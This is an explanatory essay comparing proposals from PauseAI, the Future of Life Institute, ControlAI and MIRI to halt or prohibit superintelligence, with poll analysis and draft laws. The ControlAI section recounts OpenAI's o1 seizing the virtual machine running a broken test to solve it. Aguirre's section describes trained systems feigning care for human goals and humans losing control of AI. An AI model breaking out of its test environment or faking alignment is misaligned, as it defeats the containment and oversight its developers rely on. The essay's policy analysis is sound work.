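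Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, sided with PauseAI. He wrote that in its place he would be "frantic to sever ties with PauseAI US" and would probably change the organisation's name, though he did not endorse every reason PauseAI gave. MIRI wants a halt lasting decades, so his support is some evidence that the two sides did not split over the length of the pause. A British volunteer gave a more practical reason for the split, having hesitated to join PauseAI's British chapter because they assumed that PauseAI approved of Elmore's methods.

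Many readers thought the principle was a bad one, including some who disliked Elmore's behaviour. They called it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence, since people need to judge character by actions to decide whom to trust. They also disagreed about the call for trials. One saw it as a call for violence by the state, and others replied that societies use courts so that people don't resort to violence. One commenter suspected that the principle was meant to reassure potential funders after a major one had turned PauseAI down. This is a guess, but PauseAI was short of money. In about June, da Rui and Fournes had written that their funds would last only until October, and a later donation was expected to add about two months.

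Elmore has defended confrontation in an essay. According to one sceptical reader's summary, she argues that this is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, that anger can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that naming names brings in donations and recruits. The reader objected that none of this shows that harsh condemnation moves public opinion, and that similar tactics had not worked well for animal advocates.

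Elmore had faced criticism over her conduct before. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she apologised for an error in the published description of a protest, after a critic prepared a post that she read as accusing her of lying. She called the error an unfortunate mistake and planned to have her first employee check everything the group sent out.

One defender of Elmore's approach connected the quarrel to how long a halt could last, suggesting that a durable shutdown probably requires AI research to become taboo. If so, a movement that wants a halt of many decades has a reason to shame AI researchers. But if the halt is meant to end, somebody will eventually have to restart the work, and many of the people with the necessary skills now work for the companies Elmore condemns.

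## The Future of Life Institute: from a six-month pause to a prohibition with conditions

PauseAI took its name from an open letter that FLI published on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it asked instead for a prohibition on superintelligence, with no end date. The prohibition would cover much less than the pause, because a company could obey it and still train models far more powerful than GPT-4.

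### The letter and the Statement compared

In its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first asked the labs for a public pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, FLI said, governments should impose a moratorium. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and MIRI's Nate Soares.

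The labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI supported this phrase in a footnote with a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker standard than the one for a criminal conviction, which the phrase resembles, and modern cars meet it even though they kill people.

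FLI didn't specify what would happen if the six months ran out before the protocols were ready. The words "at least" left room for a longer pause, and FLI added a general principle that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. But nine days later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) dropped "at least" and described the pause as "for 6 months". FLI admitted there that the reforms it wanted from governments, such as new regulators and liability for harm, would "undoubtedly take longer". It hoped that a pause would create the political will for them, but no leading lab paused.

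The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence with a short paragraph of context above it. More than 71,000 people have signed it.

| | Letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Developing superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | No end date |
| Who acts | The labs, or governments if the labs fail | Unnamed, though only governments can prohibit |
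| What developers or scientists must show | Audited protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" |
| The public's part in ending the halt | None | "strong public buy-in" |

FLI now targets much more capable systems than before, and has defined them in two ways. The Statement's context paragraph describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release for the launch, Hardin defined it as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everybody at 70 per cent of such tasks would be illegal only under the press release's definition. Companies could still build AGI under either definition.

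The burden of proof also changed. In 2023 the labs would have helped write the standard for their own systems. Under the Statement, the work would stay illegal until scientists broadly agree that it "will" be done safely. That requires more than a safe design, which a careless company might ignore, so the scientists would also need some confidence in the people building it.

FLI did not keep this wording in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which asks only for consensus that superintelligence "can" be built safely. The Declaration also calls for a prohibition "until" the conditions are met, which suggests that the ban then ends. The Statement's "not lifted before" only sets a minimum, so governments could keep the ban after both conditions were met. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, interpreted it as calling for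 a halt that might end.

In the 2023 letter, FLI wrote that decisions about losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but the letter gave the public no say in when the pause would end. The Statement gives the public something close to a veto, since even unanimous scientists could not lift the ban alone. FLI does not say how to measure public buy-in, which could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a good result in an opinion poll, in one country or in all of them. It also names no body to declare that a scientific consensus exists.

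### Aguirre's gate

Aguirre, a physicist, was FLI's executive director when both documents appeared. Between the two, he published an essay that went through four versions from November 2023 to March 2025 and was finally titled *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, noted that the opinions in it were his and not FLI's official position. But Max Tegmark commented on the manuscript, and by September 2026 Aguirre was FLI's president and chief executive.

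Aguirre placed his "gate" at about the level of GPT-4, which developers have since gone well past. He wanted an "indefinite hard limit" on the computation used to train any one neural network, and he treated 10²⁵ FLOP as the likely threshold between AI that competes with humans and AI that surpasses them. He also wanted to limit how fast a network could run, because people can't supervise a system that works much faster than they do. He estimated human speed at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. These limits would stop AGI as well as superintelligence, so Aguirre's personal proposal was much broader than the Statement FLI issued two years later.

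He gave four reasons to expect that people would lose control of superhuman general-purpose AI:

- Nobody has solved alignment. Training can teach a system to behave as if it cared about what people want, as some psychopaths do.
- Total obedience and total benevolence are incompatible, because people sometimes give harmful orders. A benevolent system would have to refuse them, and then its owners would not fully control it.
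- People would hand over decisions because the system made them better, faster or more cheaply, and competitors who kept humans in charge would fall behind. Taking the decisions back would be very hard.
- If one company or country had a perfectly obedient system, the others would see it as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it.

The second reason is a problem for the Statement, which requires superintelligence to be both safe and controllable. Taken strictly, Aguirre's argument implies that no system could be completely both. The conditions could then be met only if scientists accepted something less, such as a system that obeys except when an order is clearly harmful. Today's chatbots work roughly like this, though people often disagree with their judgments about which orders are harmful.

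Aguirre argued that humanity could get nearly all the benefits of superhuman AI from systems inside the gate. He quoted the economist Michael Webb, who thought that the models of 2023 could power 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth even if nobody trained anything bigger. Like Meindertsma, Aguirre thought that building superhuman AI too early might be irreversible, whereas if people waited, almost everyone would still get the remaining benefits eventually. This argument is weaker for people who are ill or old now, because some of them would die waiting for a cure. Aguirre asked whether getting cures sooner would make up for the risk, and clearly thought that it would not.

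He concluded that humanity should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever." If people decide to go further, "with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue", then "that option is always open to us". He preferred the guarantees to be provable. The 2023 essay therefore proposes a conditional prohibition that may prove permanent, and its two conditions closely resemble those FLI adopted in the Statement.

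Aguirre was more specific than FLI about who would decide. In his plan, the United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the limit. Within a year, developers would register every run above a hundredth of that limit, and manufacturers would build controls into AI chips so that a large cluster needed regular permission from a remote custodian to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that host advanced chipmaking would then set up a UN agency, which could refuse permission itself and raise the limit once it judged this safe.

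Aguirre's limit has the same weakness that StopAI admits in its own, which is that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. He made a rough estimate from image recognition, where researchers had been matching earlier results with about 2.5 times less computation each year. If general AI improved at the same rate, a developer could match GPT-4 after three years with about a sixteenth of the original computation. Aguirre accepted that governments might have to lower the cap or replace it with rules based on what a system can do.

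Aguirre's fourth reason for expecting a loss of control also implies a condition he did not list, that nations hold superintelligence through a stable, shared institution. If rivals would attack whoever held an obedient superintelligence, proof of its obedience makes an attack more likely. Aguirre thought nations could avoid this danger by creating such an institution, but he saw none "on the horizon". The Statement does not require one either. A scientific consensus that an American system was controllable would hardly reassure the Chinese government, which would want to know who controlled it.

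### Ban, prohibition or safety rule

FLI's leaders and supporters describe the same proposal differently. For the launch of the Statement, Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it" and mentioned no conditions, though Russell, one of the experts who signed, denied that the proposal was a ban in the usual sense. Aguirre said that the public thinks the race to smarter-than-human AI is "unacceptable", also without mentioning conditions. Tegmark's remark is a slogan for journalists and does not imply that he wants superintelligence banned forever, but someone who read only the two leaders' quotations would not learn that the prohibition could end.

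The signatories differ more deeply over whether the ban should ever end. Yoshua Bengio talked about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to want it to end one day. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and said it would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If that is true by definition, scientists can never agree that it is controllable. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating such machines immoral and completely unnecessary, and more safety research would not obviously change his mind. All three could still sign, just as people who disagree about alignment can sign PauseAI's statement.

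### What Americans told the pollsters

FLI released a national poll with the Statement. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, and "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers think the step from one to the other could take months or even weeks, and that supporters and critics disagree about whether to build either.

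The pollster offered both "never" and "not until safe" as answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the split for superhuman AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives it for expert-level AI. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as Transformer disclosed.)

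| How should developers proceed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64 per cent who opposed developing superhuman AI until it is safe therefore include the 30 per cent who opposed developing it at all. Hardin's press release described all 64 per cent as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, although almost half of them had chosen "never" instead. Support for a permanent ban fell to 17 per cent for expert-level AI, which is closer to what StopAI wants to forbid.

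FLI's figure of 5 per cent for the status quo counts only people who wanted developers to proceed "as quickly as possible". About 11 per cent more wanted them to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, and Bryson Gillette counted these people too as "bought in" to development under current conditions. Support for the present course was therefore either 5 or about 16 per cent, depending on whether one thinks companies are racing or following normal business processes. Tegmark subtracted 5 from 100 and announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95 per cent includes people who were unsure and people who favoured development through normal business processes.

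Respondents then rated several policies. Seventy-three per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many favoured regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. On a separate question from the one that produced the earlier 64 per cent, 64 per cent also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Since 73 and 64 add up to 137, at least 37 per cent must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. Many people probably wanted to express general caution and would have accepted either policy.

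FLI polled again in February 2026 for the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 1,004 likely voters rated the principle that superintelligence should stay prohibited until scientists broadly agree it "can be done safely and controllably, with strong public support". Forty-five per cent strongly agreed, 24 per cent somewhat agreed, 24 per cent were not sure and 9 per cent disagreed. This time voters could not choose "never", and those who held that view would probably have agreed with the principle as the closest option. The 69 per cent total therefore doesn't show that support for a conditional ban had doubled since the autumn. Voters were also less sure about this principle than about others in the same group. For example, 69 per cent strongly agreed that powerful AI needs an off-switch, and only 14 per cent were unsure.

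The polls also give a rough idea of how far off "strong public buy-in" is. If the 30 per cent who said "never" meant it, support could not exceed 70 per cent even if scientists convinced everyone else. But 67 per cent thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so some of those who want a permanent ban may also want the scientific advances AI could bring.

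When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. This fits the Statement's first condition fairly well. Only the 15 per cent who knew least about what AI can already do chose the companies most often.

### What FLI asked for in 2026

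FLI repeated the prohibition in the Declaration, which it drafted with a coalition in New Orleans in January. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) announced it on 4 March as the work of faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations. The Declaration also contains a ban, with no condition for lifting it, on companies designing AI systems that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". If the only practical way to build a superintelligence were to let an AI improve itself, this ban would still rule out building one after both conditions in the Statement had been met.

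In mid-September FLI hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which several hundred people attended. *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump there to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who had signed the Statement, thought Congress was too slow and wanted executive action. He also wanted to cut China off from American computer chips, which would presumably make Sanders's treaty harder to get. FLI brought together the two men, who agree on very little else, but these demands were their own.

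A week later, while world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) wrote in a *Statement* for FLI that every country should immediately license AI systems, hold companies liable for harm (with criminal penalties for executives), and bar companies that break basic safety rules from their markets. He also called for an immediate halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He did not mention a prohibition on superintelligence or a need for public consent.

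The licences would achieve much of what the prohibition would, because Aguirre wants companies to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they start developing it, and no company can guarantee that for a superintelligence today. But a regulator would judge the guarantee, whereas under the Statement scientists at large would make that judgement, and a company that satisfied the regulator could go ahead even if most people objected.

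Adding a halt on self-improvement to the Statement makes sense, because a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late if AGI could turn itself into superintelligence within weeks. But FLI's wording is unsettled. Four days after Aguirre asked for a halt, Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, issued a statement whose title called for pressure on AI companies to "immediately limit" recursive self-improvement. A limit, unlike a halt, could allow some self-improvement to continue.

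By November FLI was sounding more like an ordinary lobby group. After the midterm elections, its head of US policy wrote in a *Statement* that voters wanted "strong and effective guardrails now" (Kleinman, 2026). He accused AI companies of selling companions for children and replacements for workers, and of forcing data centres on communities that didn't want them. He did not mention superintelligence, and a company could stop all three practices without slowing its work on it.

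## ControlAI: prohibit superintelligence for at least twenty years, then build safely

FLI's prohibition has conditions for lifting it but no minimum length. ControlAI began by proposing a minimum length in *A Narrow Path*, its October 2024 plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least twenty years. It has since concentrated on persuading legislators to ban superintelligence outright, and the law it drafted for Britain includes neither the twenty-year minimum nor any condition for lifting the ban.

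The plan has three phases, which ControlAI numbers from zero and calls safety, stability and flourishing. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, described them in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, released on 25 October 2024. The last phase ends with what Miotti calls transformative AI, meaning very powerful tools under human control, which he distinguishes from superintelligence.

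### Phase 0: what countries would forbid at once

In phase 0, each country would immediately outlaw the kinds of AI development that could defeat all its other safeguards. The most important rule would ban using one "found" system to improve another. Miotti uses this term for neural networks, because engineers find them by mathematical optimisation instead of designing them. It would be illegal to use GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5 would stay legal, and so would improvements that people make themselves. Miotti accepted that there is a spectrum between these cases and would leave the hard ones to the courts. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers.

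One reader of the plan objected that this rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that the rule covers only found systems, which involve a small part of all AI activity. The reader answered that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system. That is true, but the rule restricts only the use of such systems to build others, so it would affect AI companies much more than a bank, which could go on using ChatGPT.

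Phase 0 would also forbid AI that can break out of its environment. Miotti's example was OpenAI's model o1. During testing, OpenAI gave it a hacking exercise that a fault had made unsolvable. The model gained control of the virtual machine that ran the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that. It never left the server, but it got past one of the barriers around it. Under the plan, a company that found such an ability would have to remove it, contain it or withdraw the model.

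The third prohibition covers "unbounded" AI, meaning systems whose developers can't predict before deployment what they will be able to do. AlphaFold easily qualifies as bounded because it only predicts protein structures. A general-purpose model could qualify too. Miotti said that a developer worried about chemical weapons might show that the model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not derived any itself. He thought such bounds were possible for general systems but said nobody had set them.

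Developers of powerful models would also need licences, based partly on how much computation they used. Because more efficient methods would make any compute limit less effective, ControlAI would also have regulators compare AI systems with people who do remote work, and treat any system that outperforms them as having crossed the compute threshold. Regulators could shut down training runs, revoke licences permanently and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

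Miotti said that none of this would stop AI in general. He expected current trends to automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence.

### Where the twenty years come from

Miotti called the twenty-year figure "a forcing function" because it makes policy writers ask whether each measure would really hold superintelligence back for that long. He chose twenty because governments are slow. They would have to set up new institutions, reach a global agreement and lay the foundations of a science of intelligence, and people usually underestimate how long big projects take. He thought a very fast effort might succeed in less time, but he knew people who considered twenty years too short.

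Miotti therefore based the twenty-year figure on a planning assumption about governments, not on a forecast of when researchers will solve alignment. It is longer than the plan's estimate of three to fifteen years for when superintelligence might arrive if nobody intervened.

The interviewer suggested that the world should hold off for as long as it takes to understand and align these systems, and that twenty years was a figure for people to rally around. "Yes, exactly," Miotti replied. On that account, the prohibition should not end after twenty years if the problem is still unsolved. He didn't describe a vote or review at that point, or say who would decide whether the problem had been solved.

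### Phases 1 and 2: an inspectorate, a laboratory and a science

Phase 1 is meant to keep national bans from collapsing when countries start to suspect each other. ControlAI would create an inspection body, the International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the nuclear agency that PauseAI also copies. A cap on the computing power of each data centre would give inspectors something like the "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, which is how long a cheating country would need to build a weapon. A country that wanted to train a forbidden model would first have to smuggle in more chips, and training would still take years. (How well this could work for decades is a question for any long ban.)

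To give countries a reason to join, ControlAI proposes the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a shared laboratory that could do more advanced research than private companies, under the kind of security that protects state secrets. GUARD would share what it had proved safe with the countries that signed. The interviewer asked whether a country like Nigeria would get these benefits, since knowledge that helps cure diseases can also help create them. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem and said GUARD might have to give some results only to governments.

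In phase 2, scientists would learn to measure intelligence. Miotti compared the present state of AI with the time before thermometers, when people could say only that one thing felt hotter than another. He wants a theory that can predict what a system will be able to do before anyone builds it. He also wants formal specifications of what it must never do, like those engineers already use for some military helicopter software. People could then use AI to automate whatever they chose. He hoped they would keep human political leaders.

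The interviewer doubted the order of these steps, because engineers usually build something first and work out the theory later, as they did with the steam engine. This is a serious objection to how the plan would end the prohibition. If nobody can understand advanced AI without building it, phase 2 may never produce the science the plan depends on. Miotti replied that an exploding factory or a crashing plane leaves survivors who can learn from it, but a failed superintelligence might not. He pointed out that the makers of the first atomic bomb had a theory that let them calculate whether it would set fire to the atmosphere. He also thought researchers could learn a lot by testing existing systems against people on real jobs. That would probably produce better measurements, but it is less clear that studying weaker systems would show how to control much stronger ones.

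### Not yet, or never

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that humanity should keep AI as a tool, "not as a successor species, not as an entity more powerful than us". More safety research would not answer this objection, since the entity would still be more powerful than people even if it behaved well. Yet he also said that nobody could risk developing superintelligence "until we know how to control it", which sounds like a temporary objection.

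Most of what he said about the end of the plan suggests that superintelligence should never be built. He described the goal of phase 2 as "not super intelligence, but transformative AI". He wanted the new science to find the level of intelligence at which AI could overpower people, so that developers could stay below it by a safety margin, like the ones engineers use for bridges. He doubted that anyone could predict the limits of a "God-like AI" even with much better understanding. He also called superintelligence a somewhat utopian dream, because no machine could satisfy everyone when some people want others to suffer and some want to be the best at something.

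The plan does not include superintelligence even after the twenty years, though the word "until" leaves room for people to change their minds. "Not yet" fairly describes ControlAI's view of powerful AI tools.

The two are hard to tell apart. If AI could automate anything people wanted, it would outperform them at most cognitive tasks, which is the usual definition of superintelligence. Miotti seems to think the work would be divided among many tools. He expected a controllable transformative AI to look in many ways like a more powerful AlphaFold, and said it would not be a "generalist agent". But since he also thinks developers could set bounds on general systems, ControlAI might one day approve a system that FLI would call superintelligence.

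Another reader, who approved of most of the plan, thought it should include a further phase to raise human intelligence. That would address the objection about power by making people more capable while AI stays below the limit. MIRI's leaders want something similar.

### From the plan to the lobbying

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computation used for advanced AI. *A Narrow Path* kept such limits, but Miotti regards computation as only a proxy for ability, so the plan added rules on what systems may do.

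After publishing the plan, ControlAI turned to legislators. In ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, individual countries act first and then build pressure for a treaty, and any citizen can help by contacting lawmakers, civil servants or journalists. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) drops the "at least" from the twenty-year plan, describing it as preventing superintelligence "for two decades".

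ControlAI first asked British lawmakers to sign a statement much milder than a ban. Its *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligence would compromise national security and asks the government to deliver the "binding regulation" it had promised on the most powerful AI systems. A politician could sign it and still oppose a prohibition. But when more than 100 had signed, Miotti said that "countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence", according to California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*.

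ControlAI has been more direct in North America. Since mid-2025 its US team, led by Connor Leahy, has briefed members of Congress and their staff on the need for a global prohibition. In Canada it asks politicians to support a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers backed the campaign to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. In September, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), a little over 70 asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban. Some of the others may support a ban but not have signed the second letter, but the larger figure does not measure support for a ban.

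A favourable assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared how fast ControlAI recruited parliamentarians with the record of eight other British campaigns, including one by Greenpeace. It judged that more funding for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously. Recruitment is easier to measure than influence on the law, and so far the government has refused to support the ban.

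### A ban without an end date

Labour MP Alex Sobel presented ControlAI's bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a mere tool. Miotti had said something similar two years earlier.

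ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, displace or get round the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, an AI that could defeat the army would be illegal even if it always obeyed its owners, so solving alignment would not make it legal.

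The draft also bans important steps towards superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human control. Deliberately making an AI materially better at any of them would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they wanted to find security flaws before criminals did, or that they had followed a safety code. The draft would also outlaw AI that does AI research largely on its own. This now includes designing AI chips, which Miotti said in 2024 the plan did not cover.

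ControlAI's draft puts time limits on lesser powers. Ministers would have to review the reasoning behind the safety precautions at least every six months, and an emergency order to a company would expire after six months unless ministers renewed it. But the prohibition itself has no expiry date, no review and no test that a developer could pass. It also binds the government and has no exception for a shared laboratory like GUARD.

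Read literally, then, the bill is a permanent ban. This is weaker evidence about ControlAI's end goal than it seems, because British criminal laws seldom have an expiry date and Parliament can repeal any of them. The treaty clause is stronger evidence. ControlAI lists five things that a worldwide agreement should include, among them inspections and ways of getting other countries to join, but not a procedure for ending the prohibition. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would halt development until it can proceed without the risks, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

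On the day Sobel presented the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not back it but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. A fortnight later, Miotti (2026) repeated the demand in a *Time* article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Its summary says governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

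Some of ControlAI's supporters have conditions in mind for ending a ban. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who signed ControlAI's British statement, argued for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an article for RUSI, a London defence think tank. He calls for preventing superintelligence "outright", but explains that this is why he signed FLI's statement, which would allow a ban to be lifted only with scientific consensus and public consent. Under ControlAI's draft, even if both conditions were met, the ban would remain until Parliament repealed the law.

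## MIRI: halt for decades, and enhance humans first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the two best-known people at MIRI, want the world to stop developing powerful AI long enough to make some people much more intelligent than anyone is now. Those people would then work out how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI also asks governments for a long halt, but its proposals hardly mention raising human intelligence. Under the draft treaty its staff published in November 2025, the halt could end without anyone's intelligence having been raised.

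### From hurrying AI to halting it

At first Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. When he looked into the question, he decided this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment instead. It changed its approach several times. In December 2020 Soares reported that its latest attempt, a set of engineering projects begun in 2017, had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting most of their effort into it.

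In March 2023, just after FLI had asked for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to impose an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. His essay for *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, proposed that countries shut down the big clusters of AI chips, cap the computation used in training and lower the cap as methods improved. Given a free hand, he might have exempted AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, but not if the exemption complicated matters at all. He wanted countries to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and to run some risk of nuclear war if that was needed to prevent large training runs.

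His rough estimate implied that the halt might have to last thirty years or more. People had needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill literally everyone, could easily take at least half as long. He called the moratorium indefinite because nobody could say when the problem would be solved, and he did not suggest that it never would be.

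Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in late 2023, announced early in 2024 that MIRI would give policy and public communication priority over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until human understanding of it had "drastically changed" and people could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. MIRI's researchers had a median guess of nine years until AGI, and Bourgon no longer expected alignment research to finish in time. Politicians had also been more receptive than he expected. Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, opened a forum that Bourgon attended by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but he knew of no plan with better odds.

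One colleague dissented in the announcement. They thought MIRI was better at research than campaigning and should aim technical arguments at regulators and AI companies, because governments would probably not pass much regulation within three years.

### An off switch first

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) turned the new strategy into a research agenda of about 400 questions. Barnett and Scher both work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which designs policies rather than AI systems. They proposed that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop the most advanced AI work if they ever decide to. The "Halt" would come later. They thought people who see no need for a halt could still agree that humanity should be able to call one.

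They compared this plan with three alternatives: a race by the US government to build superintelligence first, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as low only for the off switch and halt. They rated that plan's risk of a lasting bad regime as middling, partly because somebody would have to control the world's supply of computing power. These ratings are their own judgements. They also list as a drawback that the plan is "not a complete strategy", since a halt doesn't settle what people should do during it.

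The halt might begin as a short pause after an AI disaster and then become a moratorium lasting "years, decades, or centuries". Governments could lift it once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher thought an international scientific project might develop advanced AI slowly in the meantime, and that the list of permitted activities would grow as understanding improved. Human enhancement appears in one of their research questions as an alternative to today's AI that could make humanity wiser and more capable, along with new kinds of AI with better safety properties and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer).

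By April 2026 MIRI had become blunter about putting a halt ahead of the off switch. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda calls a global halt "the only sufficient response" and says countries should build the off switch if they can't yet agree on a halt.

### Why smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the plan for enhancement on the website of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in an answer to the question *Why would making humans smarter help?* Their argument has four steps:

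1. Engineers who use anything like present methods cannot control what they build, so a superintelligence made that way would kill everyone.
2. Alignment is not impossible, but people are nowhere near solving it, and at their present level of ability they can't reliably tell a real solution from a mistaken one.
3. AI can't solve the problem for them, because an AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.
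4. People a step or two beyond the greatest scientists in history might solve it, and might know that they had.

They support the claim about human ability with the example of alchemists, many of whom sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Someone who really knows how to do it, with nuclear physics, surely has a different state of mind from someone who only thinks so, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Researchers today get attached to their theories in the same way and often give them up only after repeated failure.

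Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat more capable than Einstein would notice when they were rationalising, and would come to expect an idea to work only if it really would. They also think enhanced people would be much safer than AI, because such people would start with human brains and ordinary human feelings.

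The case for human enhancement depends mostly on the claim about people's present ability. If only present methods fail, that is a reason to halt, but ordinary scientists could use the halt to work on alignment for as long as it took. The case for enhancement requires believing that they would probably fail even with several more decades, as Yudkowsky does. He has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", and has contrasted it with backing off to "solve it with a clever theory". He thinks that experiments on AI weak enough to be safe would still leave people guessing about dangerous AI, and that guessing correctly is too hard for them.

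The evidence for this is mostly that a small field has made little progress in some twenty years, and MIRI's own failures are a prominent part of that record. This is a reason for pessimism about the next five or ten years, but much weaker evidence about what a large, well-funded field could do in fifty. The example of the alchemists can also support the opposite conclusion, because the chemists who replaced them were no smarter but had better instruments and regularly published experiments that others could repeat.

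Like Miotti, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody gets a second try with superintelligence. So their claim about human ability depends on researchers being unable to learn enough from weak AI systems to get the strong one right the first time. If researchers can, people of ordinary intelligence might succeed with a few decades of careful work.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are very uncertain whether their plan for human enhancement would work, and that they are not experts in the relevant biology. Several biotechnology researchers have told them that promising approaches could work fairly soon. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several paths that don't rely on AI, and want people to explore others too.

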